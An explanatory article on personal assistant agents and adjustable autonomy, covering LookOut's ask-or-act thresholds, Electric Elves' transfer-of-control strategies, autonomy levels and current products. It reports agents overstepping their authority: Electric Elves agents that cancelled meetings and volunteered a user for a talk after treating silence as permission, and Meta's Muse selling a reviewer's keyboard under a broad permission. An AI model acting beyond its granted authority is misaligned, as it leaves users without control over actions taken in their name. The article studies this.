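# Personal assistant agents: when they should ask the user and when they should act alone

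## What a personal assistant agent is, and the choice between asking and acting

A personal assistant agent is software that acts on behalf of one person, its user. It might answer mail, book a restaurant, sell a second-hand bicycle or move an appointment. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, it carries out the task itself, for example by sending a message or changing a calendar. Researchers were building such agents by the end of the 1990s, and in autumn 2026 they reached the top of the app charts. The market-intelligence firm Sensor Tower estimates that Meta's agent, Muse, had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. OpenAI announced its own agents, called dots, on 29 September. OpenAI says they can schedule meetings, among other tasks, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal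 agent*.

Suppose a user has a meeting with three colleagues at 10:00 and is stuck in traffic at 9:50. The user's agent has access to the calendar and the phone's location, and it must delay the meeting, leave it alone, or ask the user which to do. If each colleague also has an agent that manages their calendar, the four agents form a multi-agent system, meaning several agents, each with its own user or task, whose actions affect one another. Delaying the meeting then changes four calendars, and any of the other agents may respond by moving something else.

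*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes agents that managed a research group's meetings. The agents' most frequent and most difficult decision was whether a user would arrive on time.

### Two errors, and a cost to everyone else

The agent can make a mistake by acting. Suppose it moves the meeting to 10:30, but the user has already found a way around the traffic jam and arrives at 10:02 to find the room empty.

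An agent can also go wrong by asking unnecessary questions. If it sends a driver in heavy traffic a question it could have answered from the map, it distracts the driver for no benefit. One such question does little harm, but a user who gets a dozen a day might as well manage the calendar alone.

Scerri and colleagues treat these as competing goals. The user often has better information, which favours asking, but interruptions take time and attention, and the user may be unable to reply. They list four rules from earlier work: ask when asking has the higher expected value, when the agent is very uncertain, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when the agent lacks the ability to make the decision. These rules can conflict in the traffic jam example. If the map gives an arrival time anywhere between 9:55 and 10:20, the agent should ask under the uncertainty rule, but under the harm rule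 it could probably act alone, since a wrongly delayed meeting is little more than a nuisance.

Those rules were developed for one agent and one user. If three people are waiting in a meeting room for a decision, they lose time even if the agent was right to ask and the user eventually gives the right answer. The wait cost is the loss that builds up for everyone involved until the decision is made. In the model of Scerri and colleagues, a decision made at time *t* is worth its quality minus the wait cost up to *t*. The wait cost never falls, and it stops growing at a deadline, by which point all the damage has been done.

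Suppose it is ten o'clock and three people are waiting. In this invented example, the user's own answer is worth 10 to the group, the agent's best guess is worth 6, and each minute of waiting reduces that value by 1. Asking is better than guessing if the reply comes within four minutes and worse after that, but the agent does not know in advance how long the reply will take, since the user may be in a tunnel. If the agent asked by email, it may not be able to tell whether anyone has read the question.

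The agent can also delay the decision by telling the other three to expect a start at a quarter past, and use the time to find out more. This is called a coordination change, an action that alters what others expect in order to gain time for a decision. Suppose the annoyance lowers the value to the group by 2 and the three stay at their desks. Then an answer from the user at any point in the next quarter of an hour leaves the group with 8, which is better than the guess. It is also better than asking the user without telling the others, if the reply takes more than two minutes. A real agent has to estimate all of these quantities, and its estimate of how soon the user will reply may be poor.

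A transfer of control hands a particular decision to someone else, usually from the agent to the user or back. With adjustable autonomy, the share of decisions an agent makes alone changes with the situation. An agent that reschedules a coffee without asking, but checks before rescheduling a job interview, has a crude form of adjustable autonomy. Scerri and colleagues consider whether and when to transfer control to be arguably the fundamental research problem in the field. They object in particular to one-time, permanent transfers, where the agent either acts alone or asks and then waits indefinitely for an answer. Both can fail badly when whoever has control does not make a good decision in time.

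### Prompts, permissions and authority

Current products often transfer control through an approval prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse one specific action before it happens, such as "Move the 10:00 meeting to 10:30?" The alternative is a standing permission, which the user gives once and which covers later actions of the same kind. OpenAI's dots offer both. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026), users can set Custom Rules that sort a dot's actions into those it performs independently, those that need manual approval and those it may not perform. When a dot has no task, it does what OpenAI calls proactive research, using connections that let it read but not send or change anything.

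OpenAI's *How Leave a Nest’s CIO caught an outdated slide with his dot*, a customer story and therefore marketing, describes how, the day before a workshop, a Japanese executive's dot noticed an error in one of his slides without being asked to check them. It suggested new wording and left the slide unchanged. Nobody was waiting on the slide, and he had a day to reply, whereas in the traffic jam example the same restraint would leave three people waiting in a room.

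Prompts and permissions help determine the agent's authority, which is the set of actions the user has allowed it to take, explicitly or by clear implication. A user who has told the agent to look after the calendar has probably allowed it to warn three colleagues of a ten-minute delay, even if warnings never came up. The agent's authority to cancel the meeting is doubtful, and it almost certainly has no authority to tell the colleagues that the user is late because of a hospital appointment.

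An agent exceeds its authority when it takes an action outside that set, whether or not the result is harmful. Cancelling a meeting without permission exceeds its authority even if all four people wanted it cancelled. An agent can also use bad judgement within its authority. For example, an agent with clear permission to delay meetings may delay one that should have gone ahead. Tighter permissions could have prevented this only by taking the decision away from the agent.

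### How a present-day assistant works

The agents that Scerri and colleagues built chose between their options using an explicit model of costs and probabilities. Most assistants now on sale are built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of program that produces a chatbot's replies, and their software runs the model repeatedly. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

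*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, follows to handle a request. The same steps apply to an agent that manages a calendar. The software that runs the model assembles a prompt containing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, and the user's request. The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something, such as looking up a travel time. If it produces a tool call, the software carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again.

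In the traffic jam example, the model might fetch the calendar on the first pass, the phone's location on the second, and an estimated arrival time of 10:14 on the third. On the fourth, it might call the tool that moves the meeting or write a question to the user. Any message to the user ends the turn and returns control to the user, whether it reports a finished job or asks for guidance. Asking and acting are therefore two possible outputs of the same step, and the loop as Bolin describes it does not calculate a wait cost.

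Whether an agent asks or acts depends partly on written instructions. Codex adds a message to the prompt that describes the sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach, and gives instructions on when to ask the user's permission before running a command. Software enforces the sandbox, but the instructions about asking work only to the extent that the model follows them. The sandbox also covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

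All this text must fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens (roughly, fragments of words) that a model can handle in one run, including both input and output. Every tool result makes the prompt longer, and an agent could make hundreds of calls in a single turn. According to Anthropic, this causes two problems. First, a model recalls the contents of its window less accurately as the window fills. The decline is more gradual in some models, but Anthropic reports it in all of them. Second, when the conversation nears the limit, the software has to compact it, or replace it with a summary, which can omit details whose importance becomes clear only later.

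A user might say on Monday, "never move anything with the auditors without checking." By Thursday, that remark is one line beneath several days of calendar lookups, and the model may not recall it. Anthropic's remedies include having the agent write notes to a file outside the context window and read them back later. Having the surrounding software enforce the rule is safer still, because it does not depend on the model's recall.

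### Five roles for the user

How much an agent involves its user is something the developer can choose. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they separate this from capability. A very able agent may still have to consult before each action, and a modest one can run alone on a narrow job. They distinguish five levels and name each after the role it leaves to the user. Their own running example is a research report on the economic effects of generative AI. Applied to the late meeting, the levels come out roughly like this:

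| Level and user's role | What the level involves | The late meeting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Operator | The user plans, and invokes or approves each action | The agent shows the likely arrival time and perhaps suggests a delay; the user decides and tells it to send the change |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent share the work, and the user can take over at any point | The agent drafts a note to the three colleagues while the user rings one of them; the user can rewrite the note |
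| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and seeks the user's views along the way | The agent asks how late the user expects to be and whether the others should start, then arranges the rest |
| 4. Approver | The user signs off consequential actions, and can set in advance which ones need it | The agent picks 10:30 and asks for a yes or no, or goes ahead if the user has exempted short delays |
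| 5. Observer | The user can read a log and press an emergency off switch, nothing else | The agent moves the meeting, and the user finds out from the log |

For a user who is driving, the step from consultant to approver matters most. A consultant has to think about an open question, while an approver can answer a finished proposal with one tap. This shortens the wait but makes it easy to approve proposals without reading them, which Feng and colleagues list among the open problems of level 4.

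The late meeting also doesn't fit well into any single level. A user might reasonably want to be an observer when the agent sends a note about a ten-minute delay, an approver if the meeting has to move to the afternoon, and a consultant before anyone cancels it. Level 4 comes closest, because the user can set the conditions for approval. Custom Rules like those dots have do something similar for one type of action at a time.

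Feng and colleagues also consider groups of agents. A system made up wholly of level 1 agents would stall because every agent would be waiting for an operator, while one made up wholly of level 5 agents might communicate so sparsely that people would find it hard to steer or audit. They propose that a third party certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, partly so that other developers can predict how it will behave. The late user's three colleagues could also use this information. If the user's agent is at level 1, they would know that it won't contact them until the user picks up the phone.

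Feng and colleagues list when an agent should consult the user as an open question at level 3, and suggest only that the model might be able to work out the right moment from context. A similar problem arises at level 4, where an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions must first recognise which actions are consequential. Their essay is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how well models do either task. They do outline a test in which an agent works with a person or another AI on standby, and evaluators look for the least involvement with which it still succeeds. This would measure how much help an agent needs, but not whether it asks at the right moments, and it would not account for the time of anyone else who is waiting.

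### Why the choice bears on acceptance

Users may switch off an assistant that asks too often or acts when it should have checked with them. Scerri and colleagues thought that an agent could not keep asking its user for input, because interruptions are disruptive and take time. They expected that many such applications would never be deployed unless agents could reason reliably about when to hand over control. A 2003 position paper directly linked user acceptance to adjustable autonomy. These were the expectations of people who built such systems, not findings about users.

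The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* describes a recent case of an assistant surprising its user. Matt Robb, a Toronto consumer technology reviewer, had given Muse an "always allow" permission that covered much more than he understood. He had assumed that the agent would still check with him. Afterwards he largely disconnected it from his apps, though he said he would consider turning it back on. One reviewer is thin evidence, and download counts do not help much because they measure how many people try an assistant, not how many keep it.

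Pestering is harder to see from outside, because a user who is tired of prompts can stop them by granting a standing permission, which is easier than uninstalling the agent. The agent then gains authority just as the user has stopped paying attention, so it is more likely to do something that surprises them.

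## LookOut, 1999: calculating whether to act, ask or do nothing

In the late 1990s Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, led a project to build LookOut, an assistant that decided whether to act, ask or do nothing. It ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely it was that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, offered to help, or opened the calendar and began filling in an appointment. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz's 1999 paper, explains the calculation behind that choice. The calculation is a worked example of the rule that an agent should ask when asking has the higher expected value.

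If a colleague wrote on Monday, "Shall we grab lunch tomorrow?", and the user read the message on Tuesday, LookOut used the message's date to work out that "tomorrow" meant Tuesday. It then opened the appointment book, filled in what it could, and left the user to correct the entry and save it. If it could not find a day and time in the message, it displayed the most relevant day, week or month instead. As a general rule, Horvitz recommends that an unsure agent do less, but do it correctly. Doing less also made LookOut's wrong guesses easy to recover from, since the user could close the window or carry on from roughly the right page of the calendar.

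### Estimating what the user wants

The calculation starts from *p*, the probability that a user with a given message on the screen wants to see the calendar or schedule something. LookOut estimated *p* with a text classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort texts into groups. Horvitz's team first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar and half not. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which learns a weight for each feature of a text and separates the two groups by the weighted total.

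LookOut kept learning after that. If the user opened the calendar within a set time of reading a message, LookOut stored the message as a relevant example, and the user could schedule regular retraining. Some of the stored examples must have been mislabeled, because people also open their calendars for reasons unrelated to the last email they read.

Horvitz gives no figure for the classifier's accuracy, and the rest of the method assumes *p* is correct. If the classifier produces 0.9 for messages where users want the calendar only six times in ten, the agent will act too readily, even if the other numbers are well chosen.

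### Deriving the thresholds

Consider an agent that can only act or do nothing. The user either wants the service or does not, so there are four possible outcomes, and Horvitz gives each a utility between 0 and 1. The expected utility of each option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(nothing) = *p* × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(nothing, unwanted)

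On a graph with *p* along the bottom, both are straight lines. Acting looks better as *p* rises and doing nothing looks worse, so the lines cross at a threshold, *p\**. Let *H* be the harm of acting when the user did not want it, u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the user did want it, u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted). Setting the two expected utilities equal and solving for *p* gives:

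*p\** = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The agent should act when *p* is above this value. If harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the agent has to be 90% sure.

Asking adds a third line. The utilities below are an illustration and do not come from Horvitz's paper.

| Option | Utility if the user wants the service | Utility if the user does not | Expected utility |
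| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 | 1 − 0.7*p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1*p* |
| Act | 1 | 0 | *p* |

One way to read the middle row is that a truthful answer always leads to the right outcome, worth 1, but asking lowers that value by 0.2 if the user wanted the service and by 0.3 if the user did not and was interrupted for no reason. Horvitz expects that asking is usually better than doing something unwanted and usually worse than doing what the user wanted without asking.

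Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.7*p* = 0.7 + 0.1*p*, which gives *p* = 0.375. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1*p* = *p*, which gives *p* of about 0.78. So the agent does nothing below 0.375, asks between 0.375 and 0.78, and acts above that. Without the option of asking, it would switch from doing nothing to acting at about 0.59. Asking helps most at that point, where it is worth 0.76 and the other two options are each worth 0.59.

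*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends the method to any number of candidate actions, with Horvitz's three options as one instance. It represents each action as a straight line of this kind and picks the action whose line is highest at the current *p*. An agent could then have separate lines for drafting a reply, sending it and asking about it.

### Context, timing and the price of an interruption

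The utilities change with the situation, and so do the thresholds. A calendar window that opens unasked bothers users more when they are deep in another task, so the threshold for acting rises. On a larger screen, the window covers less of what the user is looking at. If that raises the utility of an unwanted action in the example from 0 to 0.3, the threshold for acting falls from about 0.78 to 0.67. A rushed user loses more when the agent fails to help. If the utility of doing nothing when the user wants help drops from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold for asking falls from 0.375 to 0.3.

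Horvitz names all three influences, but the numbers here are again invented. The effect of hurry is less clear than in the example, because a rushed user may also resent questions more, which would push the threshold for asking back up.

LookOut came with default utilities, which users could replace. They could also ignore utilities and set the two thresholds by hand. Horvitz points out that a threshold set by hand still implies certain utilities, but it doesn't adjust when the stakes change. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that some current LLM agents rely on confidence thresholds that need tuning for each task, while others ignore how much is at stake. In their alternative, which resembles LookOut's approach, the agent estimates how much a question would improve its decision and subtracts the user's effort in answering. In tests on a guessing game,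 medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

Even a welcome offer can come too early, while the user is still reading. Horvitz's team therefore recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves. The delay grew with the length of the message, roughly along an S-shaped curve, and levelled off for long messages. By default, LookOut used a model based on such studies to decide how long to wait. It could also fit a model to one user's habits or wait for a fixed time the user chose. Horvitz does not report how much these methods helped.

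The cost of interrupting someone is hard to quantify, and Microsoft's researchers kept working on the problem. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes the Notification Platform, which decided whether to pass an incoming message on to the user. It estimated how busy the user was from their calendar, sounds in the room and a camera that tracked their head. A profile gave the cost of each kind of alert in each state of attention, and users could adjust the defaults with sliders. The system then priced each alert in dollars. In one example, the user was probably concentrating alone, and only two instant messages were worth the disruption.

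Horvitz and colleagues also describe "bounded deferral", in which a device holds a message until a good moment but must deliver it before a deadline. A calendar agent could do the same with its questions, if the deadline came early enough for the answer to be useful.

### Control or delegation: the 1997 debate

Horvitz opens his paper with a dispute over whether software should take the initiative. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory had debated the question at two conferences (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*). Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces where the user points at things on the screen, sees the result immediately and can reverse it, as when dragging an appointment from 10:00 to 10:30. Maes defended software agents that learn a person's habits and act for them.

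Shneiderman's best argument was that people who can predict what a program will do feel in control of it and are willing to take responsibility for the result. In a press release before the second debate, ACM (1997), the computing society behind the conference, summarised his side's view that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. His strongest evidence came from aircraft cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even if it might have helped them.

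A milder example occurred at the debate itself, when someone photographed it with Shneiderman's autofocus camera and most of the pictures came out blurred. The photographer did not know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers.

Maes's best argument was that people run out of time and attention. The web changes without its users doing anything, most users have no training, and they have more and more to keep track of. At some point they have to delegate, and a better interface doesn't remove that need. She said she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it.

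Her laboratory had already tested a marketplace called Kasbah, where agents bought and sold second-hand goods for 200 people. A user could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9 and take up to two months to sell it. The agent then haggled on its own within that price range.

Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the billing suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts itself, provided that the adaptation stays hidden from the user, as it does in a car engine. Their disagreement continued in *Designing AI to work with or for people*, a later panel by Wang, Maes and colleagues that included Shneiderman, on whether computers should be "supertools" or collaborators.

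LookOut's thresholds fit Maes's position well. She had deliberately chosen applications where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting a web page nobody wants to read, and did not claim that agents were ready for cockpits. In the formula, *H* is small for such low-risk applications, so the agent can act on a fairly weak guess.

The thresholds are a weaker answer to Shneiderman. If they change with the user's attention, hurry and screen size, LookOut could ask about a message in the morning but open the calendar for the same message in the afternoon, and the user may not be able to tell why. Horvitz's main concession to this worry was to keep the manual controls. Users could restrict LookOut to acting only when they clicked its icon, and could have a red tick appear whenever it would otherwise have acted. They could then see when it would act before letting it do so on its own. LookOut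 could also appear as a talking animated character, which seems a worse idea. Shneiderman thought such characters misled people, and Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far had been more or less invisible.

### One user, one agent, one decision

Horvitz's calculation includes only one user's utilities. That was reasonable for LookOut, because a draft entry in someone's own calendar affects nobody else. But moving a meeting affects everyone invited, and the calculation leaves out their utilities.

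It also treats each message separately, so the tenth question of the day carries the same penalty as the first unless someone has adjusted the utilities to reflect the user's growing irritation. Scerri and colleagues note that a user given many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly.

The most serious gap in the calculation is that it leaves out the chance that the user will reply late or not at all. Scerri and colleagues object that LookOut does not address this, which is slightly unfair, because the program did have a routine for unanswered questions. The animated character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The wait depended on *p* and was longer if the program detected the user saying "hmm". But the calculation of whether to ask included none of this.

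The omission can change the decision. In the example, suppose *p* is 0.75. Acting is then worth 0.75, and asking is worth 0.775 if the user answers. If the user doesn't answer, the agent does nothing, which is worth only 0.475. Asking is therefore better than acting only if the chance of an answer is above about 92%, even if an unanswered question doesn't annoy the user.

Someone at a desk who ignores an offer of help probably doesn't want it, so doing nothing may be right. But if the user is driving, the assistant can infer very little from their silence about whether to move the meeting.

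Waiting also causes losses once other people are involved. When Scerri and colleagues put LookOut's options into their own model, held *p* fixed and made the loss from waiting grow faster, the best option changed. They concluded that Horvitz's approach would need modification in many settings with several agents. In the example, once the expected loss from waiting exceeds about 0.17, asking is not the best option at any value of *p*. If the people in the meeting room lose 0.05 a minute between them, the loss reaches that level in less than three and a half minutes. Scerri and colleagues had first tried a single, fixed choice between asking and acting in their own office agents, and it failed badly.

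## Electric Elves, 2000: agents that rescheduled an office's meetings

Electric Elves, a project at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, built the office agents that failed when they made a single, fixed choice between asking and acting. Ten members of a research group there used the system heavily from June to December 2000, according to Scerri and colleagues, who were among the users. Each user had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant, which ran day and night. The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings in that time, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others.

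*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes how a Friday kept track of its user. It combined the user's calendar with activity on their computer, infrared signals inside the building and, outdoors, a GPS receiver attached to a Palm handheld computer. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting in time, Friday messaged their phone or handheld to ask whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let it go ahead without them. It passed the answer to the other Fridays, which told their own users. If the user didn't answer, Friday had to decide for itself.

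Friday faced four kinds of decision: whether its user would attend a meeting on time, whether the user was willing to take on an open role, when to close the auction for such a role, and whether to order lunch and what to have. The group mostly used the auctions to choose the speaker for its research meeting. Each user's Friday entered a bid stating whether the user was able and willing to give the talk. The agents faxed lunch orders to nearby restaurants.

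### Two decision trees and a five-minute limit

The first design borrowed from CAP, a 1994 calendar assistant that learned how its user liked to schedule meetings. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts, such as the meeting's time, the number of attendees and the user's location, and asked the user what to do. A program called C4.5 turned the facts and answers into a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an action. Following one branch, Friday might delay a meeting by five minutes if fewer than four people were attending and the user was outside the building.

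Friday also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. C4.5 built a second tree from those answers, which predicted whether Friday should consult the user. When the second tree predicted that Friday should act alone, Friday took the action that the first tree suggested. Friday thus treated a few answers as permission to act alone in situations the user had not yet met.

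Early results were promising. Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000), in *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*, tried the design on five people for two weeks and reported results for two of the more experienced ones. One user's Friday made no further errors after ten meetings, and that user gave it full autonomy. The other user's Friday kept making errors, apparently because the user chose a different remedy for each meeting, and that user gave it no autonomy. Each user gave the agent about as much autonomy as its record deserved, though thirty examples between two people are very few.

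When the second tree indicated that Friday should ask the user and the user didn't reply, Friday waited indefinitely. The other people went to the meeting room and waited for a message from the missing user's Friday, but it never sent one.

The group first tried to fix this by adding a time limit. If the user had not answered within five minutes, Friday took the action that the first tree suggested. Coordination improved, but Friday now treated the lack of an answer as permission to act, even though the second tree had predicted that the user wanted to make the decision.

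### Four failures

Once the system ran around the clock, it had four failures that Scerri and colleagues call dramatic. In one, Milind Tambe's Friday agent wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had drawn too general a rule from its examples. In another, David Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out and it had to choose an action. In a third, Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give, after another time-out and again using a rule based on a few examples.

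In the remaining case, a Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, and any one of the delays might have been sensible. But the rule left out the nuisance to the other participants, and Friday did not look ahead to see that one long delay would have been better than dozens of short ones. Asking the user might not have prevented this, since a user who keeps expecting to arrive in five minutes will keep approving five-minute delays.

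In theory, C4.5 could eventually have learned rules to avoid all this, but only from a very large number of examples. Meetings with a division director are presumably rare, so a Friday would collect examples of them slowly, and mistakes about these meetings do the most harm.

### Transfer-of-control strategies

Unlike the first, the second design allowed control to be transferred more than once. Scerri and colleagues define a transfer-of-control strategy as a sequence, planned in advance, of transfers of control and coordination changes. The agent follows the sequence until whoever has control makes the decision.

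In the researchers' notation, H means giving the decision to the human user, A means the agent makes it, D means a coordination change such as a delay, and *e* means giving the decision to any person or agent able to make it. H(5)A means "ask the user, wait for up to five minutes, then decide". The failed design used this strategy for every question it put to a user. In *e*D*e*A, the agent asks, delays the meeting if there is no answer, waits longer, and decides only if there is still no answer. A Friday agent following that strategy might have delayed the weekly research meeting by 15 minutes instead of cancelling it.

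To compare strategies, an agent needs four quantities:

- Decision quality, *Q*(*t*), is the expected value of a decision made at time *t* by whoever has control, allowing for both the chance and the cost of a mistake.
- Response probability, *P*(*t*), describes how likely an answer is at each moment after the agent has asked.
- Wait cost, *W*(*t*), is the group's loss up to time *t*.
- A coordination change has a price, *C*, which the agent pays at once, and a size, *V*, which is the number of minutes by which it moves the deadline back.

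Without a coordination change, the expected utility of a strategy is:

EU = ∫₀^∞ *P*(*t*) × [*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*

The formula multiplies the value of a decision at each moment by the chance that the decision arrives then, and adds up the results. A strategy with several steps needs one integral per step, using the response probability and decision quality of whoever has control during that step. If the agent acts immediately, no integral is needed, and the expression in brackets gives the value.

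### An example with two response times

In an invented example, the user's decision is worth 10, the agent's is worth 4, and each minute of waiting lowers the value to the group by 0.5, with no deadline. Response times follow an exponential distribution, as Scerri and colleagues also assume, so a user who hasn't answered yet is as likely to answer in the next minute as in the first. They put the average response time at five minutes for a question on the user's workstation and an hour for one sent to a Palm.

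At the workstation, waiting for the user is worth 10 − 0.5 × 5, or 7.5. With H(5)A, the user has a 63% chance of answering in time, and the average wait is 3.2 minutes, which reduces the value by 1.6. The strategy is worth 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 4 − 1.6, or about 6.2.

On the Palm, the user has an 8% chance of answering within five minutes, so the group almost always waits the full five minutes and then gets the agent's decision anyway.

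| Strategy | Average response 5 minutes | Average response 60 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H: wait for the user | 7.5 | −20 |
| H(5)A: wait five minutes, then act | about 6.2 | about 2.1 |
| A: act at once | 4 | 4 |

H(5)A comes second in both columns, and changing the time limit would not put it first. Under these assumptions, asking with a time limit is worth 4 plus the chance of an answer within the limit multiplied by (6 − half the average response time in minutes). If the average is below 12 minutes, a longer limit is always better, so the agent should wait without a limit. If it is above 12 minutes, waiting lowers the expected value, so the agent should not ask. Here, knowing whether the user is at a desk helps more than any choice of time limit.

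### When to take control back

Scerri and colleagues generalize the example with three lemmas about when a strategy should include each step. By Lemma 1, an agent that has handed a decision to the user should eventually take it back if, at some point, the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of having the user decide instead of the agent.

If the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of an answer stays the same, this comparison gives the same result at every moment. An agent that was right to ask at 10:00 is therefore still right to be waiting at 10:30. The half hour already lost doesn't affect the choice, since acting now would not recover it.

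In an office, though, each extra minute of waiting probably does more harm than the last. Three colleagues will hardly notice a wait of two minutes, but after 20 minutes they may have given up on the meeting. Suppose a wait of *t* minutes subtracts *t*²/20 from the value of the outcome, which is 0.2 after two minutes and 20 after 20 minutes, and the user takes ten minutes on average to answer. Asking and waiting indefinitely for an answer is then worth 0, and acting at once is still worth 4. Asking, and acting if there is no answer after six minutes, is worth about 5.5.

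The best limit in this case is six minutes. The user has roughly a one-in-ten chance of answering in any given minute, and the answer would improve the decision by 6, so a minute of waiting gains about 0.6. After the sixth minute, another minute of waiting loses more than that.

### What a delay does to the wait cost

A delay changes the wait cost. In the formulas that Scerri and colleagues published for this change, two terms have one sign in the text and the opposite sign in the table of equations that follows. Adding up the group's losses shows which version is right.

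Suppose the agent delays the meeting by *V* minutes at time *d*. By then the group has already lost *W*(*d*). From that point on, costs build up as they would have done *V* minutes earlier, so between *d* and a later time *t* the group loses *W*(*t* − *V*) − *W*(*d* − *V*). With the price of the delay, the total loss is:

*W*(*d*) + *W*(*t* − *V*) − *W*(*d* − *V*) + *C*

Subtracting this from the quality of the decision gives its value at time *t*, and the result agrees with the table. Suppose the cost accelerates as in the last example and is zero before the meeting is due to start. When the meeting is five minutes late, the agent delays it by 15 minutes, with a penalty of 2, and the user answers after 25 minutes. The loss is 1.25 + 5 − 0 + 2, or 8.25, which reduces the answer's value from 10 to 1.75. With the signs in the running text, the same answer would be worth 11.75, more than an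 instant one. Waiting can't improve an answer of fixed quality, so those signs must be a mistake.

In this example, the best strategy without a delay has an expected value of 5.5. If the agent instead asks, delays the meeting after five minutes and finally acts after 21 minutes, the expected value rises to about 6.9. The delay helps because it returns the agent to the flat part of the cost curve. If the cost rose at the same rate at all times, including before the meeting was due to start, *V* would cancel out of the formula and the delay would annoy people without any benefit.

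Lemma 2 states the general condition that a delay belongs in a strategy only if it is expected to save more in wait costs than the delay itself costs. In the version of the model that Scerri and colleagues worked out in detail, a delay is most valuable when the chance of an answer is neither very high nor very low. Extra time doesn't help if the user will reply within a minute anyway or is on a plane and can't reply.

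By Lemma 3, the best strategy can contain any number of delays, however large, depending on the penalties, response times and decision qualities, so no general rule can fix the number in advance. In an office, the number should stay small because each delay of the same meeting annoys people more than the last. Together, the lemmas imply that no strategy is best everywhere, and that a simple one such as asking and waiting is sometimes better than anything more elaborate.

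Scerri and colleagues also applied the model to an experiment by Michael Goodrich and colleagues, who had measured how well remotely operated robots performed when their operator neglected them. The experiment compared four control systems with different amounts of autonomy, and Scerri and colleagues described each one as a strategy. Their calculated curves had the same general shape as the measured ones. In both, neglect reduced performance less when the robot was more autonomous. The agreement is only qualitative, and Scerri and colleagues already had the experimental results when they calculated the curves.

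### Turning strategies into a policy

A user might be at their desk when Friday asks a question and in a car two minutes later. Friday therefore had to be able to change strategy partway through, so the group used a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP models an agent that moves between states and receives rewards or penalties along the way. The probability of each outcome of each action is known.

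The MDP for a single meeting had about 2,800 states, which differed in such things as the user's location, the time relative to the start of the meeting and whether the user had replied. Depending on the state, Friday could ask the user, wait, delay or cancel the meeting, or tell the others whether its user was coming.

Friday received a reward if the meeting took place and another if its user attended. It received a penalty for rescheduling, which depended on the number of attendees, the length of the delay and how soon the meeting was. It also received penalties for keeping people waiting and for contacting its user, with a larger penalty for a message to a mobile phone than for a box on the workstation screen. The fourth delay of any meeting had an infinite penalty, so a Friday could delay a meeting at most three times.

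An algorithm called value iteration then gives each state a value based on its own reward and the values of the states that might follow, and repeats the calculation until it has found the best action in every state. This list of actions is called a policy. In an example from Chalupsky and colleagues, if the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. If the user is still absent when the meeting is due to begin, Friday waits. Five minutes later, if the user still isn't there, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes without asking again.

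In LookOut, the choice depended on how likely the user was to want help. Friday's choice also depended on how long it had been waiting for an answer, because the best action could change while it waited.

Scerri and colleagues varied the policy's settings one at a time and counted the states in which Friday would ask the user. The count was highest when the penalty for a delay was intermediate, because Friday was then unsure whether to delay. When the penalty was low, a mistaken delay did little harm, so Friday acted alone. When it was very high, Friday could be confident that it should not delay, so it again had little reason to ask.

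The same pattern appeared when they varied the weight Friday gave to other people's time, but for a different reason. When that weight was very high, waiting for an answer was penalized so heavily that Friday acted alone, even though its decisions were poor. A developer who raises this weight to make an agent more considerate could therefore end up with one that consults its user less.

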